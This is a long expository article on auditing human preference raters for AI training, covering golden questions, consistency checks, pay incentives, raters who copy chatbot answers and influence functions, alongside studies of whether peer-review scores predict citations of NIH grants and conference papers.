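A rater who remembers their first choice can copy it, so the two showings should be far apart. A more serious weakness is that the model treats all carelessness as coin flipping. Someone who always clicks the first answer will look perfectly consistent unless the company swaps the order of the answers on the second showing. Swapping doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, or one who deliberately picks the worse one, as a contractor told Cox they sometimes did. Raters A and B in the earlier length example would also look perfectly consistent.

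### Golden questions

Golden questions can catch some of these raters, but pairs with known answers are hard to find when the task is to express a preference. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two criteria. The answer must be highly certain, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, a rater's answer can't show whether they considered it or guessed. The question must also resemble the ordinary ones, or raters will recognize it and save their effort for the questions used to check them.

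They suggest using a reward model to find such pairs. If it gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, its certainty is

2 × |σ(r₁ − r₂) − ½|,

which is 0 when the model has no preference and close to 1 when it strongly favours either answer. The company scores all its unrated pairs and takes the most certain ones, ideally after human experts have reviewed them. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested Skywork's reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, it predicted more than 90% of the recorded choices correctly among the most certain tenth of pairs, and two other reward models showed a similar pattern. Some of these tests were easy. For one safety dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and the recorded choices in UltraFeedback were again GPT-4's.

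The formula for expert inspection also gives the number of golden questions a company needs. If careful raters give the expected answer 95% of the time, c is 4 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.9. The two raters in the example then score 95% and 86%, as in the self-consistency check, so the company would need about 110 golden questions to tell them apart. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. The pass mark has to allow for some misses, because a careful rater with a 95% chance of giving the expected answer to each question has only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

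To test their selection method, Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions chosen using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying the question as an attention check and giving the answer to select.

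| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed either check did better on the remaining seven pairs than people who failed it, and the gap was larger for golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at identifying good raters. But the two gaps differ by only four percentage points, or about a third of one question per person. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

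The experiment also used pairs for which a reward model was more than 90% confident in the recorded choice, and counted that choice as correct. It therefore shows that people who get very easy pairs right tend to get other fairly easy pairs right, but not how they do on the close pairs that divide raters or on pairs that need specialist knowledge. A rater who reads attentively but can't follow the code in half the answers could pass every golden question.

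Golden questions also reflect the tastes of the people whose choices trained the reward model. If those people favoured long answers, the model's most confident predictions may be on pairs in which one answer is much longer, and the answer key will favour length too. In the length example, C always picks the better answer, but would be the only rater to get golden questions wrong if the key were derived from A's and B's choices. An expert who reviews the candidate questions can reject a bad key, but only if the expert doesn't share the bias.

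### How a bonus changes a rater's effort

If raters know that a check affects their pay, they may work only as hard as they need to pass it. Suppose a company uses 100 golden questions with c = 0.9 and pays a bonus for at least 90 expected answers. A fully careful rater passes 99% of the time. A rater who guesses on 7% of pairs has an expected score of 92% but passes only 82% of the time, and so risks losing the bonus. If the company uses 1,000 golden questions and keeps the pass mark at 90%, the rater who guesses on 7% of pairs passes 99% of the time. The larger test measures effort more precisely, but it also lets raters guess on some pairs with little risk to their bonus.

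As the number of questions grows, passing depends almost entirely on whether the rater's true rate is above the pass mark. A rater earns nothing extra for being well above it, so a strategic rater reduces their effort until only a small margin is left for bad luck. In the example, such a rater would end up guessing on about 11% of pairs. The company can raise the pass mark to get more effort, but then careful raters fail more often through bad luck, and the company has to pay them more to accept that risk.

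Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this bonus with linear pay, which rises in proportion to the score. They measure the gap between what the company gains from a pay scheme and what it would gain if it could observe effort directly. With a bonus, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. With linear pay it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which they prove is the best rate any scheme can achieve. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the gap to about 44% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the analysis of bonuses to other kinds of check and note that a bonus has the advantage of letting the company control raters' effort more closely.

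Other payment schemes let raters admit that they are unsure. *Double or Nothing* (2014) describes a scheme that multiplies a worker's payment according to their answers to golden questions, but lets them skip a question or state how confident they are. An option to skip would suit preference pairs, since a rater who can't choose between two answers would not have to guess.

These results assume that raters can save effort only by guessing at random. If pay depends on self-consistency, a rater can do much better by following a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. This takes almost no reading and earns the full amount under either a bonus or linear pay. Golden questions are harder to exploit this way because the rule also has to match the answer key, although it would still work if the longer answer was usually the one marked correct.

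Raters also don't have full control over their effort, and a bonus can't make them check facts if the company doesn't give them time to do it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper report about a contractor who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

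### Recognising the questions that count

Golden questions work only as long as raters can't recognize them. Companies reuse them because they are expensive to make. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that questions from a small pool come up repeatedly and that workers flag them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that workers can identify them collectively when a large batch contains only a few. This could be particularly easy in preference rating, because if most pairs go to only one rater, any pair that two raters have both seen is probably a check.

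Workers do have places to share information. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by a researcher named Litman, who found social networks where people share advice on getting paid for surveys, and Facebook posts selling Amazon Mechanical Turk worker accounts. This evidence concerns surveys, and nobody seems to have measured how often preference raters recognise golden questions. Choosing new golden questions with a reward model is cheap enough that a company could replace them regularly, a considerable advantage of the method even if the answer keys are imperfect.

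### Raters who ask an AI model

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. This rater would probably pass both checks, because the chatbot will usually make the same choice twice and, on very easy pairs, will usually agree with the reward model that chose the golden questions.

It is uncertain how many raters do this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from online workers. Of the 100 with direct experience, 44 had seen answers they believed came from an AI model, and the share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers who suspected at least one case, so they don't show how many workers use AI. The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the 44.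 When raters only choose between two answers, there is no writing style to check, so a company can examine little except how long they took.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a much more reassuring result. A detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, although it flagged 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and built the tool, which outside researchers can't test. The study looked for programs that fill in whole surveys by themselves, so the low figure doesn't rule out people who read the question and then ask a chatbot.

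Ordinary agreement statistics may favour raters who copy an AI model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found that GPT-4's choices were more closely related to human raters' choices than two experts' choices were to each other. They propose a version of correlated agreement, the payment rule that subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement. The company gets an AI model's choice for each pair, groups the pairs by that choice and calculates the score within each group. A rater who copies the same model's choices gives only one answer within a group, so chance accounts for all their agreement with others and their score is zero. Raters earn credit only for agreement that the model's choices don't explain.

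Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref by replacing some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that a genuine rater scored higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives each method's 10th percentile across the simulated groups.

| Method | Average | Worst tenth |
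|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement within AI-choice groups | 0.85 | 0.77 |

With some mixtures of cheats, the first three methods rated the cheats above the genuine raters. The new method did much better, but it works best when the company uses the same model as the cheats. When the models differ, copied answers can still be related to other people's choices, even within the groups. The method also needs at least two raters per pair, and a rater who combines their own judgement with the model's can evade it. The tests used models that are now old. As AI models get better at predicting human choices, honest raters will add less to the model's answer, and their scores will fall towards those of the cheats.

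The instructions for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, let raters use search engines and chatbots from several companies. The developers also had AI models check batches of objective pairs in advance, and discarded a pair if the rater couldn't decide which answer was better. These measures probably reduce factual mistakes, but raters who consult the same chatbot may make the same errors. Discarding undecided pairs also removes many of the close pairs on which raters' own preferences would matter most.

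### Repeating a pair with one thing changed

To catch raters who apply a bad rule, a company can adapt the self-consistency check by changing a feature of the repeated pair that shouldn't affect the choice. It can swap the order of the answers to find raters who favour answers in a certain position. It can also pad the weaker answer until it is the longer one to find raters who favour length, as *JudgmentBench* did with lawyers and legal documents.

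A partially biased rater from the length example picks the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 40% of the time when it is shorter. On 20 pairs where the better answer is longer, this rater would pick it about 18 times. After the company pads the weaker answers to make them longer, the count would drop to about 8. A rater who ignores length would pick the better answer about equally often both times. Twenty pairs are enough to reveal a change this large, but detecting weaker biases would take more pairs.

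The company has to make sure that the padding adds nothing useful, since otherwise a good rater might reasonably change their choice. It also has to know which answer was originally better, so it should start with clear pairs that an expert has checked. The main limitation is that the company can test only for biases it already suspects. Length and position are obvious candidates, but anyone is unlikely to think of testing for a preference that the raters, the expert and the company all share.

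## Whether reviewers' scores predict how the work turned out

Peer review is a good place to test outcome-based audits because the publications and citations that result from papers and grants are public. In most studies, review scores predict later success weakly at best. Researchers disagree about whether this weak relationship reflects poor reviewing or a poor test.

### NIH grants from 1980 to 2008

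The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and published their results in *Science* in 2015. Each application had a percentile score, its rank among applications that the same committee reviewed that year, with 0 as the best. The funded grants' scores averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents.

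The study used a Poisson regression, in which each extra percentile point multiplies the expected outcome by e^β. For citations, β was −0.0158, so a score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse predicts 15% fewer citations (e^(−0.0158 × 10.17) = 0.85).

| Outcome | Change when the score is one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| Publications | −7% |
| Citations | −15% |
| Publications among the 5% most cited that year | −16% |
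| Publications among the 1% most cited | −19% |
| Publications among the 0.1% most cited | −22% |
| Patents acknowledging the grant or citing its papers | −14% |

Reviewers could produce this pattern without reading the proposals, by giving good scores to applicants with strong records. The table therefore compares applicants with similar publications, degrees, earlier grants and institutions, whose proposals went to the same committee in the same year. Without these controls the drop in citations was 19%, so applicants' records explain only a small part of it. The link was also about as strong for applicants who had never held an NIH grant.

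Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. They chose this range because NIH institutes seldom set their funding line above the 20th percentile. Scores accounted for 0.78% of the variance in citations (r² = 0.0078).

They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had a better score than a randomly chosen grant with below-median citations. Guessing would give 0.5, and the scores gave 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% had no citations, although some of these may have led to papers that didn't acknowledge the grant.

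Fang and colleagues add that if the NIH could fund only half of these applications, a grant in the top half by citations would have a 58% chance of being funded. That seems too high, since an AUC of 0.54 implies about 53%. The difference may arise because scores are whole numbers, so a cut-off at 10 would fund somewhat more than half. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

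### How both results can be true

The two papers seem to contradict each other, but they found almost the same correlation. For a straight-line fit,

r = slope × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of citations).

In Li and Agha's linear regression without controls, a difference of one percentile point in review score corresponded to a difference of 5.3 citations. The standard deviation was 10.2 points for scores and 574 for citations, so the correlation was 5.3 × 10.2 / 574 = 0.09. The r² of 0.0078 gives the same correlation. With more than 100,000 grants, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.003, so chance can't explain the result.

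The same correlation is almost useless for choosing between two grants. A score one standard deviation better is associated with about 54 more citations, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation in citations. Picking the better-scored grant would identify the more-cited one only slightly more often than tossing a coin.

Scores are more useful to a funder that awards thousands of grants. Fang and colleagues found a slope of 9.6 citations per point, so the better-scored half of their grants should have averaged about 90 more citations than the other half. The AUC hardly reflects this gain because it is based only on whether each grant is above the median, so a grant with 130 citations counts as much as one with 10,000. Li and Agha's averages include the rare, very highly cited grants, and their table shows that scores were most closely related to the rarest successes.

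The slope of 9.6 may be too steep. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for funding increased, so newer grants may have had both better scores and more citations for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' skill. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year of the award, but when Li and Agha did, the link with citations remained just as strong.

Both papers also found that scores were most informative at the very top. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants with percentile scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but scores from 3 to 20 did little to separate the others. A funder whose cut-off is around the 10th percentile is therefore choosing between grants in the range where scores are less informative.

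### The effect of a narrow range of scores

Both analyses leave out every application that the NIH turned down. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) report that the NIH funded 17% of 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, and that 97% of the funded applications had scores in the best 30 percentiles. This range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes, just as it lowered agreement among reviewers of NIH applications that had all won funding.

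Let r be the correlation among all items, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among the selected items divided by that among all items. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the selected items is

r_selected = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

In Lindner and Nakamura's example from pilot training, scores on a selection test correlated 0.64 with completing the course among all candidates, but only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. If scores are normally distributed, the formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of 0.34 in that top group, so range restriction explains most of the drop but not all.

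The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how well NIH scores might predict citations across all applications. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 10 among funded grants. A correlation of 0.09 among funded grants would then correspond to about 0.26 among all applications. This is only a guide, because the straight-line relationship can't hold over the full range. With 5.3 fewer citations per percentile point, expected citations would reach zero near the 69th percentile.

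### NeurIPS papers seven years later

The NeurIPS chairs also followed up the papers submitted to the 2014 conference. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* reports that they found citation counts for all 414 accepted papers and, searching by title and author, traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. They used log₁₀(1 + citations) so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the results.

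| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 ± 0.04 |
| Likely impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| Reviewer's own confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 ± 0.05 |

The chairs concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Range restriction explains some of this difference, since accepted papers come from only the top quarter of submissions. If the relationship among rejected papers also held at the top, the formula would predict a correlation of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation of 0.05 is two standard errors lower, so the chairs may be right that scores become less informative near the top.

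The NIH data suggest the opposite. Scores were most informative among the best applications, and Li and Agha found no sign that they predicted which work would get few citations any better than the applicant's record did. But Li and Agha had no outcomes for rejected applications, where reviewers may have been most useful. The two studies therefore don't settle whether reviewers are better at recognising strong work or weak work.

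Oddly, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their opinion of the paper's quality did. The chairs suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. The two committees' confidence ratings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, so confidence seems to depend partly on the paper. A popular topic could also raise both confidence and citations, because more reviewers would know it well and more researchers would be working on papers that might cite it. Confidence predicted citations better than the impact rating did, but the difference is too small to be sure of.

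Studies of other conferences give mixed results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found weak positive correlations between scores and citations among accepted papers at most venues, and a negligible one at NeurIPS. For the 2023 papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the correlation was stronger within some fields than across all the papers, and absent in other fields.

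In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) compared reviewers' judgments of papers with the authors' own. The researchers asked authors who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank their submissions just after the deadline. They later collected 16 months of citations for 1,527 papers and compared each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers.

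| How the papers were ordered | Average citations if accepted, highest and lowest | Average citations if rejected, highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 and 13.8 | 12.4 and 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 and 17.6 | 10.0 and 9.2 |

Only the gaps for authors' rankings were statistically significant, and Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. Among accepted papers, where the comparison covers 280 authors, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Without that paper, the gap for authors' rankings would fall from 13.5 to about 10 citations, and the gap for review scores would rise from 7.9 to about 11. The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers, where the gap for review scores was almost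 zero.

### Missing outcomes and outcomes that the decision changes

The NeurIPS chairs never found 584 of the rejected papers. Authors probably abandoned many of them, and if those were the weakest, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22. Recent studies are missing rejected papers too. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree, so the dataset in *APRES* (2026), a study of AI-assisted reviewing, contains a disproportionate share of accepted papers.

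*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) has usable data on 126 ICLR submissions. The ten that human reviewers scored highest included five of the 13 most cited, compared with one expected by chance. This is better than the NeurIPS results would suggest, but the sample is small and leaves out submissions that could not be traced, which were mostly rejected papers with no preprint.

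Work that goes ahead despite poor reviews can also be unrepresentative. About 1% of Li and Agha's grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. NIH staff had funded them despite the reviews, presumably because they saw something exceptional in them. An auditor who saw only these grants might conclude that the reviewers had ranked the whole bottom half in reverse order.

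Decisions based on scores can also change outcomes. A grant pays for the research that later attracts citations, and acceptance at a prominent conference brings a paper more readers. Suppose that scores contain no information about quality, the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter of submissions, and acceptance doubles a paper's citations. If a difference of one standard deviation otherwise means four times as many citations, scores and the logarithm of citations will still correlate at about 0.15 across all submissions. An auditor would then credit the reviewers with foresight for a correlation that acceptance had produced.

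To keep the effect of the decision out of their results, Li and Agha studied only funded grants, and the NeurIPS chairs analysed accepted and rejected papers separately. This left both with a narrower range of scores. An auditor who compares only items that received the same decision will underestimate the judges' skill for that reason, but including all items risks measuring the effect of the decision instead.

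The work may also change after the review. Lindner and Nakamura found that the NIH cut budgets and shortened projects before funding them, and did so more for applications with worse scores. Staff can also ask applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers found. The original score stays on record, so if an applicant fixes a weakness and the project then does well, the reviewer's low score can look wrong even though the criticism was useful.

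The same can happen to rejected papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which tests an AI reviewing system, examines the 1,000 most-cited papers in its data that were first rejected and later published. It warns that later success doesn't show that the rejection was a mistake. Reviewers' ratings correlated with citations at 0.49 even within this group, but the researchers had selected the papers by their citations, so the figure isn't comparable with the one from NeurIPS.

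### Whether citations are a fair test

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH office that manages most of its peer review, argue that no study of funded grants and their citations can validly test that review. Besides selection problems, they object to using citations to measure scientific value. Scientists often cite a paper because it helps persuade readers. They also cite striking positive results more than equally relevant results that show little or no effect, and some findings with more than 1,000 citations have not held up.

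In their view, a proper test would require a funder to fund applications at random across the whole range of scores and forbid changes based on the reviews. It would also need a measure of impact that accounted for whether the findings were valid. They wrote in 2015 that nobody had run such a test. It would be expensive, and the funder would have to support many projects that its reviewers thought poor.

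Researchers usually reply that an imperfect measure is better than none. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge that citations don't capture a paper's influence on industry, policy and public understanding, but value them as an objective measure available for many papers. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but thought that building those measures was beyond the scope of their study.

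Random error in citations can only weaken a correlation on average, so the NIH result is good evidence that reviewers detect something that citations also reflect. That may not be quality, since reviewers and later authors may both be too impressed by striking results. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because the error could be in either the scores or the citations. NeurIPS also asked reviewers to judge impact separately from quality, so the quality score wasn't meant to predict citations.

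Whether review scores predict how a paper turns out can depend on how the outcome is measured. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate how disruptive ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 were. Review scores were essentially unrelated to disruptiveness. The 8,586 accepted papers averaged 0.760 on the measure, and the 13,716 rejected papers averaged 0.762. Reviewers may be unable to predict disruptiveness, but many of these papers are also too recent to have had much chance to be disruptive.

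### Authors' fame and gender

Citations can mislead an audit more seriously if they favour certain authors. In *What do editors maximize?*, Card and Della Vigna (2020) studied submissions to four leading economics journals. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, but among papers with equally good recommendations, those by highly published authors received more citations. Referees may have held these authors to a higher standard, or economists may cite them more than their work deserves.

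An audit that judges referees by citations would be right to fault them if they were too strict with prolific authors, but wrong if prolific authors attract undeserved citations. Card and Della Vigna tried to separate these explanations by asking specialists how many citations each paper in a matched pair should have relative to the other. They found no sign that prolific authors were over-cited. This favours the explanation that referees were too strict, although specialists who admire the same famous authors might not notice over-citation.

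In *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (2019), Card, DellaVigna and colleagues found that women's papers received about 25% more citations than men's papers with the same referee evaluations and other observable characteristics. If citations measure quality equally well for both, referees were holding women to a higher standard. The bias is larger than the gap suggests if economists cite women too little, and smaller if women's papers attract more citations for reasons unrelated to quality.

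Male and female referees did not differ in how they assessed women's papers relative to men's, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed a problem. Only an outcome measure revealed the bias they may have shared.

### Audits of individual reviewers

Removing biased reviewers can also remove useful knowledge. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how NIH reviewers treated work close to their own. She counted an applicant's work as related to a reviewer's if the reviewer had cited it, according to an American Economic Association summary. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* reports that each additional permanent committee member with related work raised an application's chance of funding by 3%.

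To judge whether the extra funding was deserved, Li needed an outcome for rejected applications too. She used papers based on the preliminary results in each application, which scientists often publish whether or not they win the grant. This largely avoids both missing outcomes and the effect of funding. As a check, she found no association between clearing the funding cutoff and measured quality.

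Li found that reviewers were more biased about their own area but also better informed about it, and that their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. An auditor who looked only for favouritism would have removed some of the people best able to tell good proposals from bad ones.

These studies compare groups of reviewers or whole review systems. Few if any audits check individual reviewers' scores against how the work turned out, and no funder or journal seems to have published such an audit or to run one routinely. Statistical corrections for individual reviewers, such as the NeurIPS model of harshness, generally compare reviewers with one another.

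Fang and colleagues cite Johnson's statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH applications, which found that reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions. In The Scientist's *Tackling peer review bias*, an official from the NIH review office responded that "we really don't know the true proposal merits".

The number of judgements is an even more basic obstacle. Suppose an auditor wants to tell a reviewer whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with citations from one whose scores have no correlation, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The auditor needs roughly

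n = (2 × 1.645 / artanh(0.2))² + 3 ≈ 270

papers from each reviewer. Most NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had four, so collecting enough would take more than sixty conferences. The auditor would also have to wait for the citations, which the NeurIPS chairs did for seven years. Pooling reviewers makes the numbers manageable, but it can then only show whether a group is biased or well informed, and a careless individual remains hidden in the average.

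## Outcome measures available for auditing preference raters

An audit of one peer reviewer against citations might need about 270 papers. A preference rater who makes 1,000 choices a week makes that many in two days, so the number of judgements is much less of an obstacle. But preference ratings have no equivalent of citations. Other researchers read and cite a paper for years after publication, while the two answers in a preference pair usually go only into a dataset, so there is no later evidence of which was better.

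A company therefore needs a substitute. It could measure the performance of a model trained on the raters' choices, trace that model's errors back to particular raters, check answers to questions that have a correct result, track what users do and say, or ask an AI model which answer is better. Researchers have used all of these methods to train or evaluate models, but seldom to check raters.

### Performance of the trained model

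If raters choose well, training on their choices should produce a better chatbot. Researchers test how much bad choices matter by adding errors to a dataset and training models on it.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect a model trained on them, using summaries and chatbot answers. They trained a large reward model on human choices and treated its verdicts as correct. They then reversed up to half of those verdicts and trained a smaller language model on the result. The large reward model compared the smaller model's answers from before and after training, and the win rate was how often the later answers were better. While the error rate was below 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of error lowered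 it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, and did harm only when the verdicts were completely random.

In newer experiments, too, models stayed fairly accurate despite many errors in their training data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on partly random choices and tested on RewardBench, a public set of pairs with agreed answers. Their accuracy was 84.3% with no random choices, 80.4% when a quarter of the choices were random, and 75.7% when half were, so a project could have half its raters' choices made at random and see accuracy fall by less than nine points.

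In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the choices in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which Wu considers too little to prompt a quality check. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank faster. For a small model, it halved when 16% of choices were reversed, and for a larger one, when 33% were.

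To test whether the reversed choices mattered, Wu used the reward models trained on them to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original choices. The more choices Wu had reversed, the less the selection helped, and with 50% reversed it was no better than picking at random. But every model trained on reversed choices gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

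Gao and colleagues concluded that the type of error hardly matters, but all three types they tested were random errors with no consistent direction, so their conclusion doesn't cover shared bias. Wu found that it matters a great deal which pairs are reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising because a single mistake on a large-gap pair affects training more than one on a small-gap pair. The result may be because Wu reversed every pair in the group, leaving no correct small-gap pairs to offset the wrong ones.

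Errors that follow a learnable pattern are worse still. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, which mostly come from programs or AI models that check answers. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors, although a different model collapsed at 30%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that accepting wrong numbers on only one side of the true answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides. If the same holds for preference data, a rater with an occasional but predictable bias could do more harm than one who often guesses.

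All of these experiments change a large share of the data, whereas one rater may supply very little of it. Suppose a rater contributes 1% of the choices and guesses every time, while everyone else is wrong 25% of the time. The overall error rate rises from 25% to 25.25%. Going by Gao and colleagues' results, the win rate would fall by less than a quarter of a point. If the win rate is about 80%, then detecting a quarter-point difference with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes roughly

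n = 3.29² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025² ≈ 550,000

test prompts for each of two models, one trained with this rater and one with an average rater instead. Chance differences between training runs would make the comparison harder still.

These numbers support the objection that Liu, Wang and colleagues raise to judging a rater by the trained model. They add that developers judge a model on dozens of metrics, so a rater might appear to improve some and worsen others. Earlier economic research proposed paying data suppliers according to the accuracy of the resulting model. Liu, Cai and colleagues consider this infeasible for chatbots because developers mix data from many sources, including choices made by AI models.

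The measure can also have the same bias as the raters. If the developer calculates win rates from public votes, and the public likes long answers as much as the raters do, choices that favour length will seem to improve the model.

### Tracing errors to one choice or one rater

A developer can try to separate one rater's contribution by training the reward model again without that rater's choices:

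effect of rater j = performance with all choices − performance without rater j's choices.

Retraining the model without each rater in turn would mean training 41 models for a group the size of InstructGPT's, which had about 40 raters. The method also works badly when raters resemble one another. If ten raters all favour long answers, removing one leaves nine who teach the model the same preference, so each of them looks almost harmless.

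*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) shows how poorly leave-one-out scores can work for image generators. It tested how well each contributor's score predicted the properties of models trained on different groups of contributors. On a scale where 100 is perfect, leaving out one contributor at a time scored 31 on the dataset with the fewest contributors, and −1 and 4 on two larger ones. The Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every possible group of the others, scored 61, 26 and 61. For each of 40 raters there are about 550 billion such groups, so developers have to approximate it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) estimates a version of it during a single training run with almost no extra computation. Nobody seems to have published Shapley values or leave-one-out results for individual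 preference raters.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a single choice without training the model again. The developer needs a small set of trusted pairs and calculates, for each training choice d,

influence(d) = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ℓ(d) is the model's error on the choice, and L(trusted) is its total error on the trusted pairs. Each ∇ is the direction of parameter change that would increase the corresponding error fastest, and H corrects for the curvature of the error. If the two directions are similar, learning from the choice also helps on the trusted pairs, and the influence is negative. A positive influence means that learning from the choice makes the model worse on those pairs.

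Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find biased choices. They reversed 6.6% of the choices in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer answers. Their trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also concise. A reversed choice had a more harmful score than an unaltered one 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a second test with flattering answers, this happened 71% of the time. Other statistical methods reached about 60%.

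Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original dataset and had people check the 100 choices with the most harmful scores. The checkers judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The method is useful for finding choices to recheck, but 38 of the flagged choices were correct and another 15 were ties, so it would be unfair to penalise a rater for a flag alone.

Min and colleagues came closest to auditing a rater in a simulation. An imaginary expert, Alice, judged 432 pairs by giving fixed weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and an imaginary novice, Bob, judged 8,218 pairs with different weights. They used influence scores to find Bob's most harmful choices and adjusted his weights to avoid similar ones. His agreement with Alice increased by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model increased by only 2.2%, even though Bob had supplied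 all its training data. This is further evidence that a model's performance is a poor measure of its raters. The simulation gave Alice and Bob the same scores for each quality, whereas a real novice might not notice that an answer is incorrect.

An auditor could estimate the effect of removing a rater by adding up the influence of all that rater's choices, but would need to interpret the lowest totals carefully. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a different method to estimate each rater's reliability, and most scores fall between 0.5 and 0.8. The raters below 0.4 had mostly judged very few pairs, so their scores reflect the lack of data more than their skill.

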